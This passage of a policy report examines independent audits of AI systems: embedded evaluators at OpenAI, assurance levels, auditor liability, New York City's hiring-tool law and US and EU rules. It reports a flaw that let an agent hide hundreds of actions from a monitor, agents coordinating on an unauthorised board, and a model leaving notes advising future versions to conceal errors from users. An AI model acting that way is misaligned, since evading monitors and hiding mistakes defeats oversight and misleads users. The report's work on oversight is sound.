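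OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting official statements on what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, an OpenAI manager, wrote that the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they assess. The company also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

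I think the critics are right about Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. But OpenAI's defence that the agreements satisfy the accord is plausible, because the accord calls for less than that. Limited access can also be enough for some questions. Transluce mainly needs the tests, the models and the transcripts to judge whether OpenAI's tests for deception are any good, though it would need access to internal messages and staff to find out whether managers ignored a bad test result.

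Mowshowitz accepts that the promise hasn't been met but still welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the assessors are credible. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will provide some evidence of whether OpenAI was sincere about deepening access.

### Depth of access and independence

An evaluator that looks deeper inside a company usually becomes more dependent on it. The evaluator needs permission to enter, works on the company's devices and sees secrets that the company will not let anyone publish. METR has acknowledged that its need for access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

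In an earlier exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. With access to internal code and some technical staff, they found a flaw that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Nobody could have found it by chatting with the product. But OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its deployed safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

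A redaction does far more damage when the evaluator cannot mention it. Suppose 30 of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and companies remove any mention of it from half of those reports. The public then sees 85 reports that look clean, but 15 of them, or 18%, omit a serious problem. If evaluators can say that a redaction affected their conclusions, readers can set those 15 aside and have more confidence in the other 70. Evaluators can describe such limits without revealing trade secrets, so I would give up a fair amount of access before giving up the right to describe them.

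Anthropic has promised Accenture more access than OpenAI has given Transluce, but Accenture has closer financial ties to the company it evaluates, because Anthropic pays for the evaluation and works with Accenture commercially. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace. A company could combine the access promised to Accenture with the looser financial ties of Transluce, but it has little reason to do so voluntarily. Evaluators who refuse a company's terms get no access, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR, in a report WAMC published, that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

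Splitting the work between embedded and outside evaluators would reduce the problem. Embedded evaluators could check the training records and the monitoring system, while outsiders could buy ordinary accounts, test the answers, and publish whatever they find. Suppose the embedded team reported that the company tests every update for dangerous medical advice, but the outsiders found that the advice got worse after an update. Readers could tell only by comparing the two reports that one of the findings or the company's tests must be flawed.

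### What these reports tell an ordinary user

The public can learn from such reports whether an AI company knows what its systems are doing. The Hugging Face report showed that about 1,200 agents could coordinate for days on an unauthorised board. The November assessments may show whether training rewards deception and whether OpenAI's tests would detect it. This information is useful to voters, regulators and companies that plan to let agents run their computers.

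The woman with the tight chest would learn very little from the four assessments about the reply on her phone, because none of them measures how often a released product answers medical, legal or other everyday questions incorrectly. An assistant could answer 15% of questions about chest symptoms incorrectly and still pass all four, as long as its errors were not deliberate and the company's monitors worked.

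The work closest to her question is about models that hide their mistakes. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to leave notes for its future versions during training, advising them to conceal errors from users. Apollo's work on training incentives could help explain how this behaviour starts, and Transluce could find out whether OpenAI's tests would catch it in a released model. Either result would help her judge how far to trust the assistant when it sounds sure, but she still wouldn't know how likely it is to be wrong about her chest.

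Embedding could answer her question if somebody used it for that purpose. A company has the messages that real users send and a record of which version of the product answered them, which outside auditors of health advice usually lack. Two doctors working on site could draw 500 messages about chest symptoms at random, grade the replies and leave with only the counts, so that no patient's message left the building. OpenAI would have to reveal less about its technology than it does to Apollo. The doctors would need the right to publish the error rate whatever it was, and to say if the company had kept any messages out of the sample.

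## Standards, accreditation and legal duties for auditors

Suppose two independently funded doctors have graded 500 real replies about chest symptoms and report that the assistant missed 8% of emergencies. Someone still has to decide whether 8% is acceptable, whether the doctors were competent, and how to detect carelessness in their work. People who relied on an overly favourable report may want compensation, and the company may sue over an accurate but embarrassing one. Accountants and drug regulators have had decades to work out answers to such questions, while AI auditors have only several proposals and a few new laws.

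### Criteria to audit against

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) stated that no standards existed to ensure the quality of the model evaluations that the European Union's AI Act requires. More guidance exists now, but it is mostly about how to run a test. NIST, the American standards agency, has proposed a high-level standard for AI testing that would not prescribe methods, because the methods are changing too fast. In July 2026, government institutes from ten members, including the United States, the EU and Kenya, issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). It covers automated tests, in which a language model often does the scoring, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australia's Department of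 Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' industry body, has published an outline that concentrates on "critical safety capabilities" and the measures used to control them. Probably none of these documents tells an auditor how many heart attacks a health assistant can miss and still be acceptable.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets baseline conditions for an independent evaluation. Brundage and colleagues list what a report should disclose under it: who the evaluator was, what the evaluation covered, how the developer limited access, and what the evaluator was not free to publish. They also cite its principle that evaluators should choose their own metrics and criteria for success. A reader of such a report could see, for example, that the developer had a right to delete findings. But an evaluation could meet all these conditions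 and still use bad medical reference answers, because AEF-1 regulates only the relationship between evaluator and developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses similar conditions for evaluators who work inside a company, and adds that a developer with too much control over the evaluators' notes can undermine the assessment.

Without shared criteria, an auditor can still check whether a company keeps its own promises. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules generally require AI companies to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must achieve. A company that promises to "test regularly" and does so would pass such an audit even if the tests went badly.

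Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields from nursing homes to company accounts and concluded that auditors need narrow questions. They consider "Is there bias?" too vague and prefer to ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act. For the health assistant, "Is it safe?" could become "Does it send at least 95% of people with an emergency to hospital, and at most 15% of everyone else?" Two auditors could answer that question and compare their results. Setting these thresholds means deciding how many unnecessary hospital trips are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency. A public body is better placed to decide that than an auditor who wants the company to hire them again.

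Raji and colleagues also found evidence that rules can be too detailed. More rule-based standards reduced auditors' errors in Belgium, but other research suggests that very detailed standards make auditors complacent and worse at handling unusual cases. An auditor with a checklist of 40 chest-pain scenarios might not check how the assistant responds when a user writes in two languages.

Companies can also misuse the criteria after the audit. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised that it was 100% accurate according to a civil liberties group's methodology. The main complaint against Clearview was about how it had obtained people's photographs, which had little to do with accuracy. To limit such claims, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that every finding be attached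 to a stated version of a product, with stated users and uses, and never to a brand. Under that rule, a company that passed a test on chest symptoms in adults could not advertise "an independently verified health assistant".

### Accreditation and someone to check the auditor

Auditors need training to apply even clear criteria consistently. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

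Accreditation is formal recognition by an oversight body that an auditor is competent and independent. Raji and colleagues prefer it to a government licence for each auditor. Several studies found that stricter licensing of accountants and dentists did not improve their work, and licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do a job. Raji and colleagues also want accreditation to be open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups, because academics may pursue new questions rather than ones that matter to the people affected. A patients' association could then qualify to audit an AI health assistant if it hired competent graders.

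Accreditation is useful only if an auditor can lose it. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw it from a food auditor that certified a supplier later linked to an outbreak of disease. An equivalent regulator for AI would need to know when AI systems cause harm, so Raji and colleagues propose a national incident reporting system, which could also help auditors decide where to look. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how well the homes did at their next inspection. However, some people are less likely to complain than others. Residents of poor neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, and the woman with the tight chest may never learn that the assistant's advice was bad.

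Raji and colleagues observe that reporting works best when the people who report have good information, as banks do when they tell the tax authorities what their customers earned. For health assistants, emergency departments are probably the closest equivalent. A nurse who asks patients whose heart attacks were treated late whether they consulted an app, and which one, would learn more in a year than the company would from a complaints page on its website.

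After the Enron scandal, the United States created a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect financial audit firms. One study found that its inspections improved audit quality by driving weaker firms out of the market. Another found that auditors it could inspect did better work than those it could not, although the second group mostly audited foreign companies and may have differed in other ways. Raji and colleagues want something similar for AI, as do Brundage and colleagues.

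The two designs differ mainly in whom they are meant to serve. Raji and colleagues design for people whom an algorithm has harmed, so they add the incident reports and a register where anyone can look up a summary of every audit. Their board would set the scope of audits and could forbid auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues design for companies whose secrets an auditor must see. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026, according to MINT. Their "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit whose standards a government approves. It could pay better salaries than a ministry, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. People from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold many of its board seats, and several governments could appoint and remove members so that no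 single government controlled it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that such a body could test audit quality by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This is easy for the health assistant if the first auditor saved the replies. It is harder for an audit of how a company makes decisions, because the staff will already have heard the questions and may give the second auditor better-rehearsed answers.

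### The four AI Assurance Levels

An accredited auditor can still do a superficial audit, so readers need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The auditor mostly accepts what the company provides and looks for mistakes at the lower levels, and also looks for deliberate deception at the higher ones. The third column below applies each level to an invented claim by the maker of the health assistant: "We test every update on chest symptoms before release."

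| Level | Time and access | How the auditor might check the claim | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access through the API, some internal documents | Read the testing policy and interview the person responsible | A gap between the policy and what staff do; any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, test logs, decision records, interviews in several departments | Rerun a sample of the tests and check that the tested model is the one users get | A skipped test outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
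| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, all relevant staff and records | Watch each release as it happens | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | Use signed hardware records to confirm what ran, and when | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

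Brundage and colleagues estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 for all companies with highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. For the last two dates, they assumed that large investments would be made soon.

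Independence requirements also rise with the level. From AAL-2, auditors must be accredited and observe cooling-off periods, and from AAL-3, someone other than the auditee must fund the audit. A company that pays its own auditor therefore can't get past AAL-2, however much access it grants. This seems right, because an auditor paid by the company may not report everything it finds, even with complete access.

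The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, though a user could easily misread them as grades for the product. An AAL-3 audit can find, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible. The woman would learn more from a cheap test of 500 real messages that gave modest assurance than from an audit that gave near-certainty about the company's data centre. A label that shows the level should therefore also state which claim was audited.

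### Liability for careless audits

Courts have been reluctant to make auditors pay everyone who relied on them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly certified a company's books did not owe damages for negligence to a lender who had trusted them. The court feared that a single mistake could otherwise expose an accountant to unlimited claims from strangers. A user of an AI health assistant would be in the lender's position, with the extra difficulty of proving that she read the audit and that it led her to stay in bed instead of seeking care.

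Medical products offer a less discouraging precedent. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, certified the quality system of PIP, a French firm that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. Courts in Germany and France thus reached different outcomes over the same certificate, and an AI company may have users in a hundred countries.

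Brundage and colleagues worry about the opposite problem. Auditors are small compared with AI companies, and they might refuse to audit the riskiest systems if they could owe huge damages. Suppose an audit earns a fee of $500,000, and careful work costs $150,000 more than careless work. A careless audit has a 5% chance of leading to a successful claim, and a careful one has a 1% chance. If the claim would be for $100 million, even a careful auditor's expected damages are $1 million, twice the fee, so the auditor will turn the job down. If the law caps damages at $1 million, careful work reduces expected damages by only $40,000, which is less than the extra $150,000 it costs. At a cap of $10 million, careful work reduces expected damages by $400,000, and the remaining $100,000 can be covered by the fee. Nobody has the figures needed to set the right cap for AI audits, and a legislator who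 guesses could easily remove the incentive to be careful.

A cap on auditors' liability also leaves losses above the cap uncompensated, unless the developer remains liable for them. Some proposals would instead shield developers from lawsuits if they submit to an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn against granting this protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people. If the law also protected the auditor, a user harmed by an AI system's wrong advice might have nobody to sue.

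### Protection for good-faith testing

An auditor may break a company's terms of service to find a fault in its system. Raji and colleagues report that outsiders who studied online platforms have faced legal pressure. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. Adan and colleagues note that testers of AI models face the same risks and can also lose their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts demanded legal protection, among other things.

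A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal claims as long as they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want one for good-faith testing, modelled on the rules under which many software companies let outsiders look for security holes. Testers who disclosed problems responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information would be protected from lawsuits and account suspensions. Companies could promise this on their websites without waiting for a law, but the protection would be weak because a company could withdraw its promise after a bad report.

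Brundage and colleagues would protect testing on several conditions, one of which is that the rules of engagement are disclosed. This would be awkward for an audit of a health assistant, because a good audit includes some questions from accounts that the company can't recognise. The auditor could disclose the method to the company but give the list of accounts only to the oversight body. If the company later claimed that the accounts belonged to fraudsters, the oversight body could confirm that they did not.

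### Judging the statements themselves

The oversight bodies described so far would check the auditors who check companies. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposed institutions that would judge what AI systems say, which addresses the problem of users who cannot verify outputs more directly than the other designs. Some would evaluate and certify a system's truthfulness before release, and others would rule on statements it made to real users after release.

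They suggest a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Unlike a ban on lying, this standard doesn't require deciding whether an AI system can intend to deceive. It also doesn't judge advice by its outcome. If the woman's message described classic warning signs, the reply "this is not dangerous" would be negligent even if she woke up feeling fine.

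Evaluation before release can measure an error rate, and rulings after release can catch mistakes that the test questions missed. But there would be few rulings if they depended on complaints. If the assistant wrongly told 2,000 people a year to wait and 1% of them complained, the judges would see 20 cases. Those could be enough to expose a recurring mistake, such as ignoring jaw pain, but the judges would learn almost nothing from them about how common the mistake is. The judges could also review a random sample of conversations, if users consented and the company handed over the logs.

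A ban on falsehoods also doesn't cover answers that are true but useless. "Chest tightness has many causes, and many are harmless" is accurate, but it could keep someone at home who needs an ambulance. An assistant could avoid every negligent falsehood by being vague. The judges would therefore need a second standard for what medical advice must include, and doctors would have to write it.

Evans and colleagues consider political capture the most serious objection to their proposal. A body with the power to declare statements false could become a censor, or a government could use it to spread propaganda through every chatbot at once. A narrow remit reduces the danger, since a panel of cardiologists that rules on chest symptoms would be of little use for propaganda. But some danger remains even in medicine, where governments have had strong views on vaccines and abortion. No country appears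 to have set up such a body.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires audits of some AI hiring tools but lacks most of the institutions needed to support them. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

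The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may publish this result and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that chose candidates at random would score well, with ratios close to 1.

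The law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the tool or its maker, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues had already criticised the bill for not specifying how to select or vet auditors.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The others did not necessarily break the law, because New York City's rules cover only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

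This discretion probably also affects which audits the public sees. An audit with a bad ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, so an employer that expects a bad ratio has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. The 18 published audits therefore likely show better ratios than the tools in general use would.

The state comptroller, New York's public auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. When the staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, about three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department.

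Better call handling would help only a little, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that a tool rejected her. Patients who get bad advice from a health assistant are in the same position. A law that requires audits of such assistants should therefore publicly list the covered products, instead of letting each company decide whether its product is covered, and pay inspectors to look for missing audits without waiting for complaints.

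### What current law requires

Most of the new American laws are about independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The table compares the main laws, including the EU's.

| Law | Who must be audited | For what | By whom | Who sees the result | Accuracy of answers to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use covered hiring tools, yearly | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | An independent auditor whom the employer chooses | The public, in summary | Not covered |
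| California, SB 813 | Nobody | – | Organisations that the state designates | – | Only if a company volunteers |
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | – | Auditors who must register with the state by 2029 | – | Not covered |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Catastrophic risk | Qualified independent professionals | – | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developers must evaluate their models; a voluntary code adds outside evaluators | Systemic risks, such as help with weapons | The developer, and outsiders under the code | The EU's AI Office | Not covered |
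| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers of listed systems | Several requirements, including accuracy | Usually the provider itself | Regulators; accuracy figures go into the instructions for use | Covered for listed uses |
| US FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developers, every six months | Catastrophic risk | Organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce | – | Not covered |

(A dash means that the law requires no audit or that Kalkar and colleagues mention no rule.)

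California passed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. Under SB 813, organisations can earn the state's designation as verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that no company has to hire them. The maker of a careless health assistant can simply not hire one, even if the maker of a careful assistant could do so to show its product's quality. Voluntary seals have also attracted the wrong applicants before. AB 1405 at least creates a public record of who calls themselves an AI auditor.

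Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory, but only for the largest developers and only for catastrophic risks. The requirement would not cover a health assistant that missed one heart attack in ten. Connecticut has a smaller pilot, for which the state can select up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards it sets. The pilot could test health assistants if those standards included medical accuracy.

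Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that an OpenAI executive has endorsed the bill's third-party reviews. Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as a proposal in November. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. For now, the only national commitment to outside audits is the voluntary White House accord.

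The bill would license competing verifiers and hold them to one standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, considers this one of the model's main strengths. Competition also lets companies pick a lenient verifier, and relying on catastrophes to identify lenient verifiers would be slow and harmful. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill lacks truly independent verification and doesn't require records made at the time of each decision. Without such records, a verifier who visits every six months has to rely on what staff remember or choose to write down afterwards.

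The EU's AI Act is the only law in the table that mentions accuracy. It will require providers of high-risk systems, including those for triaging emergency patients, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use, but these duties do not apply yet. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. An outside body assesses compliance if the product is also a medical device of a kind that already needs outside approval. Whether a chatbot counts as a triage system or a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker declares. The woman might get the same advice from a certified triage app and from a general chatbot that labels its answers "for information only", but only the app would have to meet the accuracy requirement.

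The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act says they should bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The code also says evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term.

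Kalkar and colleagues criticise this focus on catastrophes. They want verification to cover everyday harms, and the products people use as well as the underlying models. They would decide which uses need an independent check by how severe and reversible the harm could be and how vulnerable the people are, so the same model might need one when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. An assistant that advises people with chest pain would be a strong candidate by those criteria. Two of the four authors work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could get more work from a wider mandate. They still describe the laws accurately on this point, since the enacted state mandate and the federal bill both cover only catastrophic risk.

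Prosecutors can sometimes use consumer law to challenge claims about an AI system's accuracy, without an AI statute. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' records, and advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 outputs. The attorney general of Texas accused it of deceptive marketing. The company admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed in a 2024 settlement to disclose how it calculated such figures or hire an independent auditor to substantiate them. By the rule of three, that auditor would need about 300,000 outputs in a row without a severe error. This approach depends on the company having advertised a number, so a prosecutor would have no such claim to test if a company published no error rate for its health assistant.
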